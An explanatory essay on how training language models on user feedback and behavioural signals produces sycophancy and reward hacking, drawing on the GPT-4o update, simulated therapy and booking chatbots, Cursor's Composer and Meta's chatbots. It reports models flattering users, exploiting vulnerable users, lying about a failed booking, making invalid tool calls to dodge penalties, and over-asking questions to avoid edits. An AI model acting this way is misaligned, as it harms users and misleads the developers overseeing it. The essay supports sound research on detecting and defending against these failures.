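Before training, an answer's reward and its success rate correlate at 0.90, so the signal would look very good to a developer checking the log. Users benefit from light training on this signal but end up much worse off than before training if it is strong.

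Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when a trait such as unearned praise will spread. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses that have the trait. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among those responses and $m_0$ the average among the rest. In the first section's notation, training changes the share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z(x)}\,(m_1-m_0).$$

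The trait spreads whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Under weak training, this happens when responses with the trait have a higher average reward than responses without it. Under strong training, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest rewards, so a trait can spread even if responses with it usually get low rewards, provided a few get extremely high ones.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement over accuracy, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. They had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates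 grew, the selected response agreed with the mistake more often on the prompts where agreement had scored better, and less often on the others.

They also conjecture that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone who believes a falsehood will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it. Thumbs ratings are collected this way, but nobody appears to have tested the conjecture.

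### Thumbs and the GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

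The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy* (flattery and undue agreement). It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

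Before release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released it. The A/B test was a weak check because it partly measured thumbs ratings, which the model had been trained to improve.

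The behavioural evidence was misleading too. The New York Times investigated the episode in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the newspaper found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also write that company leaders received puzzling emails in March from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. So the April update probably worsened an existing problem.

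OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to block a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned an early testing phase that users could join to give feedback. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

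OpenAI introduced a more direct fix with GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. On an offline test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI does not say whether the scorer used in training also produced these figures. If it did, they may overstate the improvement.

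### Users who are easy to please

The GPT-4o update's flattery was fairly easy to notice because the model flattered people in general. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced a less visible kind of failure in simulation (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used KTO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over several rounds on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Some gave the chatbot good ratings when it encouraged them to give in, while others preferred sound advice.

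Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained model encouraged those users and gave everyone else proper advice. It could identify the 2% from background notes implying they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The results were similar with notes that didn't call these users gullible.

A model that can recognise the vulnerable 2% of users doesn't have to compromise between them and the other 98%, because the objective has a separate optimum for each prompt, and the notes are part of the prompt. The training method may also have given vulnerable users extra influence. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) reports that Williams and colleagues sampled 160 conversations per round and trained on the ten best and ten worst. At 2%, about three of the 160 would involve vulnerable users, and these could supply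 up to three of the ten positive examples.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad feedback when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of making them.

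Adding safety examples did not work well either, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In the therapy setting, they improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but hardly reduced its harmful behaviour. Even without these examples, training on feedback often left sycophancy and toxicity scores unchanged. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores showed no difference, presumably because the tests included no one like those users.

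Eshuijs and colleagues repeated three of these settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and a different training method, which compares several responses to the same prompt. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable. Larger models exploited them less in the therapy setting (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when users asked a general chatbot whether to try something harmful (0.81) or asked about politics (0.72).

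In further experiments, larger models responded better to explicit warnings, such as a therapist's role or a note that the user was vulnerable, but they were also better at detecting from a user's writing style that the user wanted approval. In the therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited vulnerable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, which suggests that protection there came from safety training rather than size.

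Testing the models before training would not have shown which ones would go wrong. Qwen's models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all initially treated the two groups alike, but the 4-billion-parameter model ended up exploiting vulnerable users more than the two smaller ones did. All of these models are much weaker than current assistants, and neither study used real people. But the 2% result requires only that a few people are easily manipulated and that the model can recognise them.

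### What Cursor's models learned to avoid

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that after Cursor trained its Tab model on real programmers' behaviour, using the kind of reward described in the first section, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them. If the two models had equal opportunities to make suggestions, programmers accepted only about 1% more in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. Cursor was partly aiming for this, because bad suggestions distract people, but someone who saw only the acceptance rate might think the suggestions themselves had become much better.

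Cursor's Composer model, which edits code and runs commands, learned to avoid penalties in ways Cursor had not intended. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described training it on live use and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the measure of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, while dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%.

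Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, an attempt with a success probability of $p$ scores $2p-1$ on average. This is negative when $p$ is below 50%, while a discarded attempt carries no penalty. Cursor deliberately uses the same arithmetic in Tab's reward for staying silent. It fixed the problem in Composer by counting invalid calls as failures.

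Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Questions are sometimes appropriate, but the reward didn't limit how often the model asked them. The rate of edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. Cursor hasn't published the new formula.

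Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed when real people are trying to get work done. This is plausible for a broken tool call, because a programmer can see that it achieved nothing. It is less convincing for a bug that nobody notices for a month, because the faulty code would count as a lasting edit until then.

### Why Meta kept its behavioural classifiers out of the reward

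Meta had similar signals for its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, but decided not to use them as direct rewards. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for these chatbots. The goal was engagement, so the reported gains show that people used the chatbots more, not that the chatbots helped them.

Nie and colleagues based their main reward on trained annotators' comparisons. They also trained classifiers to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or leave written feedback. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up agreed well with the main reward model. But the researchers found four biases that made the classifiers too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning.

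One problem was that users often ignored an early clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the classifiers favoured long answers over questions. Composer's reward did the opposite, favouring questions over answers. People also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, which favours pleasantries, much as hearts favoured farewells in the experiment by Han and colleagues. The share of positive labels also varied widely between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could predict reactions from the activity alone. Finally, the reward models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier messages.

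The team ended up using only the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up, to help choose responses for the model to imitate. They didn't train separate chatbots on continuation and thumbs-up, so we can't tell from their work which signal is easier to exploit.

### Could a model raise its success rate by losing users?

An outcome signal seems safer because flattery can't solve a compound interest problem. But a success rate also depends on who is counted. Let $n_u$ be the number of users with prior knowledge $u$, $q_u$ the share who stay long enough to produce an outcome, and $s_u$ their success rate. The developer measures

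$$\frac{\sum_u n_u\,q_u\,s_u}{\sum_u n_u\,q_u}.$$

The policy can raise this number by helping people more, or by lowering $q_u$ for people who would probably fail.

Suppose 1,000 experts and 1,000 novices get the step-by-step answer, and everyone takes a test the next day. As before, 92% of experts and 50% of novices succeed, or 71% overall. Now suppose the assistant becomes condescending and drives away 600 of the novices before the test, while the success rates among the remaining experts and novices stay the same. The overall success rate rises to 80%, although 300 fewer people succeed. Measuring learning gain would not necessarily prevent this, because the developer can calculate it only for people who take the second test.

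This is a theoretical argument, as there appears to be no published case of an assistant raising an outcome score by driving away weaker users. There is better evidence that models can influence which tasks are counted. Composer did so by making broken tool calls, and the simulated booking chatbot did something similar by talking people out of booking.

A model could score higher on some common measures by losing users. One is engagement depth, which Nie and colleagues define as the average amount of use among people who used the chatbot at all. If 50 people chat for ten minutes a week and 50 for two, the average is six minutes. If 25 of the lighter users leave, the average rises to 7.3 minutes, although nobody is chatting more. Meta also tracks engagement breadth, which includes everyone in the test group and would fall in this case.

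If the developer counts missing outcomes, such as those of students who drop out, as failures, the success rate in the compound interest example falls from 71% to 56%, which correctly shows that the change was harmful.

Behavioural signals are harder to exploit than explicit ratings when a user would notice a bad response and have a reason to act on it, as with code that won't run. But a return visit can result from flattery as easily as from help, and a model can exploit any label if it can influence whether that label is recorded.

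### Do the defences work?

The most obvious defence is to combine several rewards, so that a response which exploits one loses points on another. This works only if the penalty is large enough. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops a trait from spreading, which is $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ in the notation used here. In the opening example at $\beta=0.1$, subtracting 0.57 from the reward for answers with unearned praise would keep them at 1% of all answers, and overall success would rise to 69% instead of falling to 17%.

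They have not trained a model with this penalty, and it requires a reliable detector of undue agreement, which the model could learn to exploit during training. OpenAI put a similar idea into practice with its sycophancy score for GPT-5. The GPT-4o episode also shows that adding a reward can weaken existing ones. Han and colleagues at Meta limited the damage by trying different weights for the heart reward, but a developer can choose a weight this way only after noticing the exploit.

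Another defence is to penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. In the example, the success rate is 62% with this penalty and 17% without it. But the penalty applies equally to useful and harmful changes, so a strong one also prevents improvement. Average drift is also a poor way to detect harmful changes, because it can hide large changes that affect few users. If a model's behaviour changes completely for 2% of users and not at all for the rest, the average drift is a fiftieth of the drift for those users.

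Staying close to the starting model also keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. A reward model can quickly become outdated. In Nie and colleagues' study, one trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices 72.5% of the time on that month's test data, but only 56–58% of the time on three later batches. Retraining on new data restored the accuracy. The chatbot had changed between batches, but its users and their topics may have changed too, so the policy's drift may explain only part of the drop.

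Some evidence supports holding one signal back as a check. Version 12 of Meta's social chatbot beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model trained on users' conversations, well above the usual 50–65%. According to another reward model, trained on internal testers' conversations, it won only 43.7%. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning and try to keep win rates below 65%. The next three versions did better, but the team had also changed the training data and the annotators' instructions to reduce the use of emojis, so the limit may not explain the improvement. A single failure is also little evidence for setting the limit at 65%.

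The signal used to check a model needs different weaknesses from the reward used to train it, and OpenAI's A/B test did not meet this requirement. A check also becomes less useful the more often the developer relies on it. A developer who tries twenty versions and releases the one that scores best on the check is optimising the check too, though more slowly than training optimises the reward.

Delayed audits, in which the developer asks people days or weeks later how things went, have the least evidence from real products. The best support comes from the RLHS shopping study, where two chatbots got almost the same ratings until buyers learned what they had bought. OpenAI's promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight is consistent with this approach, but it has not published results from such an audit.

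An audit that averages over all users can still miss the kind of harm Williams and colleagues found. Suppose 10% of people regret following an assistant's advice, and a new version raises this to 60% for the vulnerable 2%. The overall rate rises only to 11%, and a random sample of 1,000 people could easily miss that change because its margin of error is almost two points. The developer would have to look separately at the groups whose ratings rose most after the update, and read what the model had told them. Language models could do some of the reading, but in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, these models recognised open encouragement of drug use much more reliably than a chatbot's attempts to talk someone out of a booking.
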